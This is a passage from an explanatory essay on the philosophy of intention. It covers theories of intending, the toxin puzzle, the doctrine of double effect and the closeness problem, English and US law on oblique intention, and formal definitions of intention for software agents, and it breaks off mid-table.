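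Hugh McCann thought Bratman's account posited more states of mind than it needed. Bratman has to distinguish intending to hit a target from the "guiding desire" of someone who is trying to hit it, though both look very much like intention. He also has to say that the phrase "with the intention of" is ambiguous, because the player steers with the intention of hitting target 1 but, in Bratman's sense, does not intend to hit it. McCann instead keeps the Simple View and treats consistency as a demand that other considerations can outweigh. On his view, the player intends to hit both targets, and this is one of the unusual cases in which it makes sense to have inconsistent intentions.

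Núñez proposes a weaker demand, which someone who agrees with McCann about the game could accept. It forbids a person to intend two ends if he believes that merely intending one would prevent the other. The player is not good enough at the game to think that intending to hit target 2 would ensure that he hit it, so he can pursue both targets. If target 2 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, he would sabotage his own efforts by intending to hit both. Núñez argues only that nobody has made a case against the weaker demand, not that it is correct. Accepting it would remove much of the force of Bratman's argument, because his fourth step needs the stronger demand. Bratman could still reply that intentions are useful for coordination only if people can combine them into a single plan, and that no single plan can include hitting both targets.

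### Intention as a kind of belief

If the nephew told an accomplice "I'm going to do it on Monday", it would be odd for him to add "but I might not". Paul Grice pointed out this oddity and thought that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it.

Grice imagines a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then admits that he may be in prison by then because the police want to question him. Grice thinks the man should have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison. Davidson thinks the man's first statement was accurate but misleading. People could never list every obstacle that might stop them, and adding "unless something prevents me" would tell the listener almost nothing.

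A person can expect to trip over a step without intending to, so philosophers who connect intention with belief hold that an intention involves more than expecting to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), Grice thought that a person who intends to do something wills himself to do it and believes that he will do it as a result. Gilbert Harman first described intentions as conclusions of practical reasoning, and later as beliefs about one's own actions that can guide and motivate those actions. Kieran Setiya holds a view similar to Harman's later one. For David Velleman, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. In his early work, he explained this by people's desire to know what they are doing, which inclines them to do what they expect to do. Bratman objected that the same desire should make a person who expects to trip over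 the step more likely to trip.

These theories offer a simple explanation of why intentions should be consistent. If the nephew intends to be at the pump on Monday and also intends to be at the seaside all day, he believes two things that can't both be true, which everyone agrees is a fault. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of one of his later books, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman replies that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Someone who misreads his own intentions may have consistent beliefs even though his plans conflict, and we still would not call him rational.

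Davidson's best-known counterexample is a man who intends to make ten carbon copies and presses hard on his pen. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, but he doesn't believe that he is. In a second case, a man intends to post some bills on his way to work, but he knows that he is forgetful and doesn't believe that he will.

One reply is that both men intend only to try. This is more plausible for the copier, who knows that he is trying. The forgetful man may not believe even that he will try, because he may be thinking about something else when he passes the postbox. The reply also doesn't fit how people judge success. If the copier produces nine copies, he has tried, but he would not say that he had done what he intended.

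Belief might instead come in degrees. Grice's condition would then require only that a person think success more likely than not. Bratman objects that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should be rational to intend both, since intentions are meant to combine into plans. Suppose the nephew thinks he has a 60% chance of getting the poison past the gate and, independently, a 60% chance of finding the pump unguarded. He meets the condition for intending each but not for intending both, because he gives himself only a 36% chance of managing both. Setiya suggests a condition without a threshold, which requires only that forming an intention make a person more confident of acting than he would otherwise have been. The forgetful man can meet that condition, but it makes the connection between intention and belief much looser, and so weakens the explanation of why intentions should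 be consistent.

The theory also faces an objection about evidence. People need evidence to predict that they will go for a walk, but not to decide to go for one. Grice thought that if deciding were a way of forming a belief, it would be "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman and Harman reply that a person may form a belief if he knows that he will have enough evidence for it once he has formed it, as someone does when he knows that his decisions are effective. A critic can object that this would allow a man at the edge of a chasm to believe he can jump it, without any evidence that he can, if he knows that believing it would make him succeed. Few people would call that belief well founded. Setiya answers that people may go without evidence only for things they know how to do.

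Sarah Paul argues instead that a person is directly aware of intending to do something and infers that she will do it, or will at least try, unless she changes her mind. On this view, the belief is a normal result of the intention and not part of it. This would explain why "I'm going to do it" expresses an intention. The forgetful man would also be no problem, because he has the intention but declines to infer that he will act on it.

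### Being already under way

Philosophers who follow Anscombe doubt that intention is a state of mind that exists before or behind the action. They point to how people use verb forms such as "is crossing". A woman is crossing the road as soon as she steps off the kerb, even if a car then knocks her down and she never reaches the other side. People also say "he is visiting the zoo next Thursday" about someone who hasn't left the house. Michael Thompson proposes that a person who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it intentionally, even if they have made so little progress that it would be strange to mention it.

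Thompson supports this with a pattern in ordinary explanations. Someone could explain why the nephew is buying poison by saying that he is killing his relatives or that he intends to kill them. Either answer would also explain why he intends to buy poison. If intending to do something is a way of being in the middle of doing it, all four explanations are of one kind. Since a person can be in the middle of an action but not of a fact, the theory also explains why people intend to do things, whereas they believe that things are so.

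An intention also differs from a belief in what counts as a mistake. If the nephew believes he is pumping but the handle has come loose, his belief is wrong. If he intends to pump and absent-mindedly walks past the shed, Anscombe would say the mistake is in his performance, not his judgement.

The carbon copier is easier for these philosophers to explain. He may doubt that the tenth sheet will come out, but he knows that he is in the middle of making ten copies, just as the woman knows that she is crossing the road. The forgetful man is harder to explain, since he has not begun to post anything and does not expect to.

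Other cases count against the theory itself. Buying flour and eggs for a cake seems different from starting to bake it, and criminal lawyers may need the same distinction between preparing a crime and beginning it. Someone may intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. A defender can insist that even this person has begun acting to some minimal degree, but then it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turning. He still intends to walk the shortest route, but it is hard to see how he could be in the course of walking it when he is no longer on it. Some intentions also have no single action as their object, such as an intention to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio, or to have wine or dessert but not both.

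*Disjunctivism about Intending* (Levy, 2021) rejects both Thompson's view and the view that intentions are states like plans. Levy thinks a person who acts with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or failing in an attempt to do it intentionally, and that no single state of intention is common to the two cases. This helps with the man who has taken the wrong turning, since he is failing in an attempt to walk home by the shortest route.

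The theories disagree about what the police would need to establish if they arrested the nephew on Sunday night.

| What an intention is | The nephew intends the murder on Sunday if | What defenders still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| An all-out judgement | He judges without qualification that poisoning the family is desirable | How people settle on things they do not think best |
| A plan | He has settled on poisoning them and reasons from there | Why it is rational to keep to a plan when dropping it would be better |
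| A kind of belief | He believes that he will poison them, and the belief can move him to act | How people can intend things they doubt they will do |
| Being under way | He is already in the course of poisoning them, however little he has done | Wrong turnings, and intentions with conditions attached |

The police would probably look for evidence such as a receipt for the poison, a note of the caretaker's hours or a cancelled trip. Bratman's theory would lead them to expect such evidence, which is one reason people who define intention for machines have often started from his account.

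### The nervous climber

Davidson's requirement that a desire and a belief cause the action raises a problem he never solved. The easier version involves what happens after a person has acted. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses. The noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the death and his attempt caused it, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that for someone to have done something intentionally, events must roughly follow their reasoning. Here they did not, because the gunman expected the bullet to hit and kill the man and had not considered a stampede.

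In the harder version, the problem arises inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Armstrong's suggestion does not help, because events followed the only plan there was, which was for the grip to loosen and the man to fall.

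Adding an intention to the desire and the belief doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He shakes because he intended to, but he does not shake intentionally. Similarly, the nephew might stand over the cistern with the open bottle, tremble at the thought of what he was about to do, and drop it. The poison would reach the family because he intended it to, but he would have dropped the bottle by accident.

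The obvious remedy is to require the intention to guide the movement as well as start it. A torpedo guides itself by correcting its course. Similarly, a person who deliberately shakes his hand as a signal can make the shaking faster or slower, but he cannot adjust shaking caused by nerves in this way. However, people can also guide movements that they do not directly make. A woman whose left arm is paralysed may push it along a path with her right hand. Her intention guides the left arm the whole way, but that arm's movement is only an effect of what she does with her right hand. Alfred Mele suggested that the intention must control the action without working through an earlier action. But people move their arms by contracting muscles, and on Davidson's view contracting a muscle may itself be an action. If so, most ordinary movements would fail Mele's test.

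Anscombe thought the search for the right kind of causal route hopeless. Other philosophers think that the connection between an intention and carrying it out is too basic for anyone to define. They can still explain intentional action by intentions, but they give up on explaining what it is for a person to act in terms of events in which nobody does anything. The problem remains for philosophers who want that explanation, as Davidson once did. He eventually said that he despaired of spelling out the right route. Bratman offers sufficient conditions for hitting a target intentionally, one of which is that success must depend "in an appropriate way" on the player's skills. He says that he has not worked out the details, and "appropriate" would have to be defined in a way that rules out cases like the nervous climber's.

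### A million dollars for an intention

Deviant causation separates having an intention from carrying it out. *The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), describes a case in which the reasons for the two differ. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You need not drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

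Forming the intention is harder than it sounds. If you plan to form it tonight and drop it in the morning, you do not intend to drink the toxin. You might then consider really drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will make no difference. You can foresee now that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. It is hard to see how you could be settled on drinking while knowing that.

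The contract forbids you to promise a third party that you will drink the toxin, arrange to lose your fortune if you don't, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make yourself forget the terms. This leaves you trying to form the intention at midnight by gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin".

Kavka takes this to show that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the action itself. They are not inner performances or commands to oneself, because you could produce one of those on time. A person can't intend whatever he likes, any more than he can believe whatever he likes. Kavka also concludes that people judge an intention both by its consequences and by the rationality of the action intended, and that when these standards conflict, the agent must be irrational in some respect. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not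 universal, agreement that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention simply by deciding to.

David Gauthier's view of commitment suggests how a rational person could win the money. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes him as saying that it can be rational to commit to an action that one expects to be worse than some alternative when the time comes. It is then rational to keep the commitment, provided that one expects to do better than if one had made no commitment at all. Someone who commits to drinking and then drinks gets a million dollars and a bad day, while someone who never commits gets nothing. On this view, a rational person can see in advance that drinking will be rational, so nothing prevents him from intending it. But in the afternoon he can have the million without the bad day by leaving the vial alone, and Gauthier has to say that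 this would be irrational. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's answer and a related one by Edward McClennen.

The puzzle arises even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) considers a version with a fallible lie detector, and puts the accuracy of existing methods at about 70 to 80%. Suppose the detector is right 75% of the time, both about people who intend to drink and about people who only say so. A sincere person then has a 75% chance of getting the money and a liar has a 25% chance, so having the intention is worth an extra $500,000 on average. That value rises from nothing at 50% accuracy to the full $1 million at 100%. Drinking the toxin the next day earns nothing, however accurate the detector is.

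The toxin puzzle is hardest for people who accept that intentions depend on reasons for acting, that a rational person does whatever is best from now on, and that a rational person can respond to any sufficiently large reward. Kavka rejects the third claim and Gauthier rejects the second. Bratman's theory says that intentions resist reconsideration, but this does not obviously help. A person could keep his plan to drink the toxin until the afternoon only if he declined to reconsider it. At midnight he would have to expect to decline, even though he could already see what he would conclude if he did reconsider.

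Kavka earlier discussed a similar conflict in a paper on deterrence, where the intention is conditional. A kidnapper who wants a ransom may have a good reason to intend to kill his hostage if the family refuses to pay, because a sincere threat is more convincing. If they refuse anyway, killing the hostage will not get him the money and may well lengthen his sentence. A family that thinks he is rational might therefore doubt that he means it, so he would have an advantage if they thought he was irrational.

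## Intended harm and foreseen harm

A kidnapper who shoots his hostage may know that the shot will wake the neighbours. He expects both the death and the noise, but he intends only the death. Sometimes a death is the side effect. The wage-earner at the pump foresaw deaths but did not intend them, so he was not malicious. The distinction may also affect whether a killing is permissible, and sometimes determines whether a person has committed a crime.

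### Two bombers

Philosophers usually draw the distinction with a pair of wartime pilots, an example with a real background. Di Nucci reports in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that British orders in June 1940 required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets. By November, their orders were simply to aim at the centre of a city.

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's version of the example. A terror bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children, terrify the population and so weaken the enemy. A tactical bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. The two raids kill the same number of children, with the same certainty, and do equal damage to the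 enemy's war effort.

The pilots differ in what would count as failure. According to Duff's *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, an intended effect is at least part of the agent's reason for acting, and if it does not occur, the action has at least partly failed. If the children survived, the terror bomber's raid would have failed, while the tactical bomber's raid would have succeeded and he would be relieved.

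Bratman derives three further tests from the role of intentions in planning. The first is whether the pilot has to work out how to cause the deaths. The terror bomber has to find out when the school is full and which bombs will go through its roof, but the tactical bomber does not. The second is whether he has to rule out plans that would prevent the deaths. Suppose each pilot's side could make a troop movement that would help the war but alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. The terror bomber has to oppose it because it would ruin his plan, while the tactical bomber can welcome it. The third is whether he would adjust his actions if the deaths seemed unlikely. If the children moved to another building, the terror bomber would change course to follow them, but the tactical bomber would still fly to the plant.

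The pumper who knows about the poison and wants only his wage resembles the tactical bomber. He doesn't work out how much poison would kill the family. He could accept extra money to deliver bottled water to the house. If the family went away for a month, he would keep pumping and not look for them. On all three tests, the deaths count as a side effect. The nephew, by contrast, would check the dose, refuse to deliver the bottled water and find out where his relatives had gone.

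It may seem odd that the tactical bomber can think hard about the children's deaths, go ahead, and still not intend them. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets out the puzzle as three plausible claims that can't all be true:

- A rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
- A rational person who considers an important side effect and goes ahead has decided to bring it about.
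- People intend whatever they decide to do.

Gilbert Harman gives up the claim about what people decide. On his view, the bomber decides only to destroy the plant and merely believes that the children will die. Rozeboom thinks this excuses people too easily. He describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview but hasn't fully faced his decision, because he treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than chooses. Rozeboom, like Bratman, prefers to deny that people intend everything they decide. A decision ends deliberation, so it includes the bad consequences the person has accepted, whereas an intention guides what he does next. If this is right, the tactical bomber chose the deaths even though he can truthfully say that he did not intend them.

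### The doctrine of double effect

Bratman is interested in the psychology of the two pilots and leaves open how much the difference matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can matter because it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

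Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The terror bomber violates the doctrine because he intends the children's deaths and uses them to win. The tactical bomber may satisfy all four conditions if the plant is important enough. The wage-earner at the pump satisfies the first three, since pumping water is harmless in itself, he does not intend the deaths, and his wage does not depend on them. But a wage is far too weak a reason to let a family die, so he violates the doctrine too.

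Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm can be wrong even if nobody intended it, though people often take the doctrine to be more permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who may not treat kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain. Plausible versions also require people to keep the harm as small as possible, and Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some extra risk themselves to do so. The doctrine can also allow intended harm, as when a surgeon amputates a limb to save a life. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid intentionally killing an innocent person, but a secular version may require only a stronger justification for it.

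Di Nucci doubts that the doctrine of double effect explains the difference between the pilots. Suppose both believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would weaken the enemy equally. The terror bomber then chose to aim at the children when he could have pursued an equally effective aim that did not require anyone's death. Di Nucci thinks that this choice is what he did wrong, and that we can condemn it without the doctrine. Now suppose that their beliefs differ. The tactical bomber may have chosen not to target the school only because he thought that terror would not work. Had he thought otherwise, he might have done exactly what the terror bomber did. A defender can answer that the doctrine concerns what a person does, not what he would have done with different beliefs. Di Nucci also reports that he looked for the supposed moral intuition about the two pilots in experiments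 and found no evidence of it.

### The closeness problem

Jonathan Bennett raised a more basic difficulty. The terror bomber needs the enemy government to believe, until it surrenders, that the children are dead. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. He could therefore say that he intended only to make them seem dead, and that their actual deaths were a side effect.

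The tests described so far do not refute him. If the children were safe in a shelter that their government did not know about, his raid would still succeed, and he would have no reason to go back and bomb the shelter. McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the problem is widespread, because hardly anyone needs another person's death as such. If people intend only what is strictly necessary for their ends, almost no killing is intentional, and the doctrine permits nearly everything it was supposed to forbid.

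*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's well-known example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. The explorers behind him will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a hired gunman agrees to shoot the first mammal he sees in a zoo, who turns out to be the zookeeper. He argues in court that he intended to kill a mammal and that it was irrelevant to him that the mammal was human.

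In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney (2006) replies to Bennett that the terror bomber needed some way to make the children look dead. He could have tried holograms or drugs, but he chose to kill them, so killing them was his means.

Delaney's answer works for Bennett's example but not for a variation by Mark Johnston. An enemy government is hiding in a fortress, and its only information comes from screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. It will surrender if it sees that they have. The explosions alone are enough to bring about the surrender, and the deaths do not even help to create the appearance of death. Delaney's answer also seems to conflict with a common view of self-defence. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that this person intends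 to stop the attacker and not to kill him. But if killing the children is a means of making them look dead, then killing the attacker would seem to be a means of stopping him.

### Widening what counts as intended

Pruss (2020) compares an intention to an arrow whose target is the act that it is wrong to intend. One way to deal with closeness is to widen the arrow, so that someone who intends one thing also counts as intending whatever is close enough to it. Foot took this approach, though she admitted it would be hard to say how close is close enough.

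Delaney defends her. He thinks that a rational person who intends to blow a man to pieces must also intend to kill him, even if he has no use for the killing and hates the thought of it. He accepts that nobody has found a precise standard of closeness, so he supports the idea only with reservations. The danger, which Delaney calls "backsolving", is that people will first decide which actions are wrong and then describe their bad results as intended. That would make the doctrine circular, and experiments suggest that moral disapproval influences what people call intentional.

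Bennett suggested that two results are inseparable if an ordinary person could not conceive of a way to produce one without the other. We can easily imagine a bomb accurate enough to destroy the plant and spare the school, but not a way to restore people who have been burnt to ashes. Delaney objects that it is unclear how to apply the test to new cases. He describes a pilot whose guidance system finds a weapons store by following the movements of civilians nearby. The pilot aims at the civilians, although their deaths are of no use to him. Delaney thinks the pilot intends to kill them, and compares him to fishermen who catch tuna by casting their nets over the dolphins that swim above. He concedes that reasonable people can disagree about both cases.

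The wage-earner at the pump shows how uncertain the standard is. He intends to put this water into the family's cistern, and he knows it is poisonous. Some people will think the poisoning is too close to the pumping for him to deny intending it. Others will say his act is no closer to the deaths than the tactical bomber's is.

### Changing what it is wrong to intend

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that the doctrine of double effect should be about intending to involve the victims rather than intending to harm them. In what he calls direct agency, a person deliberately involves others in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they suffer harm from it. In indirect agency, the person either does not involve the victims for his purpose or does so in a way that is not what harms them. Quinn holds that harmful direct agency needs a stronger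 justification than equally harmful indirect agency, because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his purposes.

On this account, the terror bomber intends his bombs to hit the children because this serves his purpose, and the bombs kill them. Whether he also intends them to die doesn't matter. The tactical bomber has no use for the children, and the wage-earner at the pump has no use for the family if he gets paid whether or not anyone drinks the water.

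Quinn's definition is too broad, however. McMahan imagines someone who asks a wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. The uncle suffered harm because his relative involved him in a plan, so this seems to be direct agency, but asking him was not wrong. A court that summons someone for jury duty also uses that person and restricts her liberty. Quinn responds by applying the doctrine only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. But suppose the relative wants to inherit the uncle's money and sends him out hoping that lightning will kill him. The request still violates no right, so Quinn can't explain why it is worse than the innocent one.

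Fischer and colleagues also found the opposite fault. In one case, some people want to save valuable books from a bomb in a library. They send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, they send her to put the books in a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her while she is there. She forgets her instructions, carries the bomb away instead, and dies. On Quinn's definition, only the first case is direct agency, because in the second she never did what they intended. The definition therefore implies that Mary's mistake makes their conduct easier to justify, which is hard to believe.

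McMahan repairs the definition by considering what the agent intends and believes, and not what actually happens. An act is direct agency if the agent intends some effect on a person and one of the following is true:

- The effect is itself bad for that person.
- The agent believes that the effect is harmful under another description.
- The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause serious harm or make it highly probable.

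The terror bomber meets this definition because he believes that bombs landing on the children will kill them. The relative who hopes for lightning also meets it, because the purpose of the errand is to expose the uncle to that risk. Jury duty is still direct agency, but McMahan thinks that a person's duty to serve, consent or guilt can cancel the objection to direct agency. This means giving up Aquinas's explanation of self-defence. On McMahan's view, a person may use the flame-thrower because the attacker is guilty, not because the death is unintended.

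In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the attempts to define closeness and concluded that the problem is probably insoluble for any doctrine about intending harm. They think the failure stems from a deeper problem with the claim, often made by defenders, that it is wrong to aim at evil. If "evil" means something morally wrong, the claim says only that it is wrong to aim at what is wrong, which explains nothing. If it means something bad for somebody, aiming at it is not always wrong, as surgery shows. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), they had already defended a principle close to Quinn's, limited to cases in which the agent foresees the harm and can't achieve the good without it. The intention that matters under their principle is the intention to use people, rather than the intention to harm them.

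This approach also has drawbacks. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation uses a risk to the patient as her means of saving him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as direct agency, so something else, such as the patient's consent, has to explain why the operation is permissible. Philosophers still disagree about how serious the closeness problem is. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) argues that critics have exaggerated it and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness, while *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* concludes that its strongest form remains unsolved.

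### Whether intention affects permissibility

Some philosophers accept that the two bombers have different intentions but deny that this affects what they may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend, as if he had to decide by "looking inward". In her view, the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the war, the target and the children.

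McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that a conscientious pilot works out whether the raid is permissible before he forms his intention, so he does not look to his intention for the answer. If a pilot already plans to kill the children to spread terror, we can tell him that he may not bomb for that reason.

In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his wife dead and plans to give her what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. McMahan answers that he may, but not with the intention of killing her. McMahan adds that "permissible" can mean permissible given the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs, and that because Alfred is mistaken, his act is permissible in some of these senses but not in others.

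T. M. Scanlon describes a woman who hates a man and rescues him only because his death would give his heir, her political rival, more money for a campaign. According to Scanlon, people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. If the woman can't see the man's life as a reason to save him, it must be permissible for her to save him for the reason she has, since otherwise she would have to leave him to die. McMahan replies that it isn't wrong to want to limit a rival's funds by acceptable means. The doctrine of double effect forbids wrongful intentions, and hers is merely unattractive. He also denies that what people are permitted to do depends on what they can choose. Someone who could easily save a stranger is obliged to do so even if he can't see why her life matters.

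Scanlon thinks intentions matter in another way, because they reveal whether a person deliberated badly. He still has to explain why terror bombing is wrong when tactical bombing is not. He argues that the rule against killing civilians has an exception for attacks that bring a military advantage, such as the destruction of weapons, and that spreading terror does not count as one. McMahan replies that military advantage matters only because it helps to achieve a just cause, and terror might achieve the same cause. The difference must then lie in how the killing contributes to victory, and the terror bomber uses it as a means.

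McMahan thinks that people who reject the relevance of intention will struggle to avoid one of two unwelcome conclusions. Either terror bombing is permissible whenever equally deadly tactical bombing would be, which is roughly Bennett's view, or both are wrong, which would rule out almost any modern war. Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that if people have stringent rights, the doctrine is either false or unimportant. These arguments don't affect whether the terror bomber is malicious. Thomson and Scanlon can say that he is and still deny that his malice makes the raid impermissible.

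### Oblique intention, purpose and knowledge

Lawyers say that a person "obliquely" intends a result when they foresee causing it but don't aim at it. The term comes from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which considers the death of King William II, whom Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag and did not wish to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to hit the king as the stag, Bentham says that he killed the king intentionally, but only "obliquely". If Tyrrel killed the king from hatred or in order to rob him, the killing was, for Bentham, directly intentional.

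Modern lawyers usually require more than Bentham's even chance. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, separates purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what he does. Either is enough for murder under the Code, so it would count both the nephew, who kills his relatives purposely, and the wage-earner, who kills them knowingly, as murderers.

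English law reaches a similar result by stretching the word "intention". Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intention if the father had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too broad and replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter. It held that a jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant knew this. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that this foresight is evidence of intention but not intention itself. An English jury could therefore find that the wage-earner intended to kill the family,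 but the law does not strictly require them to.

These rules let the courts largely avoid the closeness problem. A man who blows up a school in peacetime, knowing that the children will die, can't escape a murder charge by saying that he needed them only to seem dead. But the rules also cover people whom the doctrine of double effect might excuse. In 2000, the Court of Appeal considered whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would save one and certainly kill the other. Two of the three judges held that the surgeons would intend the death in the *Woollin* sense. The court allowed the operation, but these two judges had to find a justification for it because they could not simply call the death a side effect.

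The difference between purpose and knowledge still matters when the result is uncertain. Suppose the poison is old and has only a one-in-ten chance of working. If it works, the nephew has killed his relatives purposely, because he was trying to kill them. The wage-earner, who knew the odds and did not care, has killed them recklessly, not knowingly. This can be murder under the Code if he showed extreme indifference to human life. The difference also matters for people who help. A shopkeeper who sells the nephew the poison, knowing what it is for but wanting only the sale, is generally not an accomplice to murder under the Code, because an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or assisting the crime.

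## Definitions of intention written for machines

English judges generally decline to define intention for juries. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes a 1985 ruling in which Lord Bridge told judges to leave its meaning to "the jury's good sense". But a programmer who wants a trading program never to intend to mislead the market needs a definition that the program can compute. Courts may also need such a definition when a program causes harm that its owner neither ordered nor expected.

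### Choice with commitment

In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention as choice with commitment. They expressed Bratman's theory of plans in a logic with symbols for an agent's beliefs, its goals, and the beginning and end of its actions. Roughly, an agent is committed to a goal if it believes the goal is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An agent intends an action if it is committed to having done it. Without such a commitment, a delivery robot that wanted to take a parcel upstairs could drop the errand whenever it preferred another.

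To intend a state of affairs, the agent must also have a plan for reaching it, and events must not go in a way the agent didn't want. The last condition deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought agitates Louis so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

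The logic cannot represent how much an agent values different outcomes, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It is also hard to apply to a neural network, which learns from examples and contains no readable list of goals.

### What a court would need

Ashton starts from criminal law, because a definition that courts don't recognise would give programmers little protection. An agent can have intentions only if it can choose between actions, predict their results, make plans and prefer some states of the world to others. A learning program that tries actions at random to find out what they do can hardly intend the results.

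Ashton then lists twelve conditions for a good definition. Some are familiar: the agent must have had an alternative, must actually act, and must foresee that the action could cause the result. Others come from particular legal problems:

- An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill.
- An agent intends the necessary means to its ends. In 1960, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.
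- An agent can obliquely intend a side effect that it thinks almost certain.
- Intention depends on what the agent believes when it acts, and not on whether it succeeds. A man who plants a fake bomb that the police have sold him as a real one intends an explosion.

Ashton's definition of direct intention requires an aim, which can be explicit or implicit. An agent has an implicit aim if it could have done something less likely to cause the result. This seems much too broad. The wage-earner at the pump could have gone home, so under this rule he would directly intend the family's deaths. Ashton argues that courts reason this way about someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But taken literally, the rule makes almost any foreseen and avoidable harm directly intended, leaving little for oblique intention to cover.

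Ashton's definition of oblique intention is more useful. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the effect is almost certain to follow from the action or its success. Suppose a man plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a one-in-ten chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they are almost certain to die if his plan works, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The wage-earner whose poison has a one-in-ten chance of working does not obliquely intend any deaths, because he can earn his wage without anyone dying.

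### Getting the same result another way

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a counterfactual test. An agent intends a result of its action if guaranteeing that result under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, for illustration, that the payment is worth 100 to Bob, that the risk and trouble of starting a fire subtract 10 from that, and that he does not care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him.

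| What would happen even without the fire | Value to Bob of leaving the garage alone | At least as good as burning it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No |
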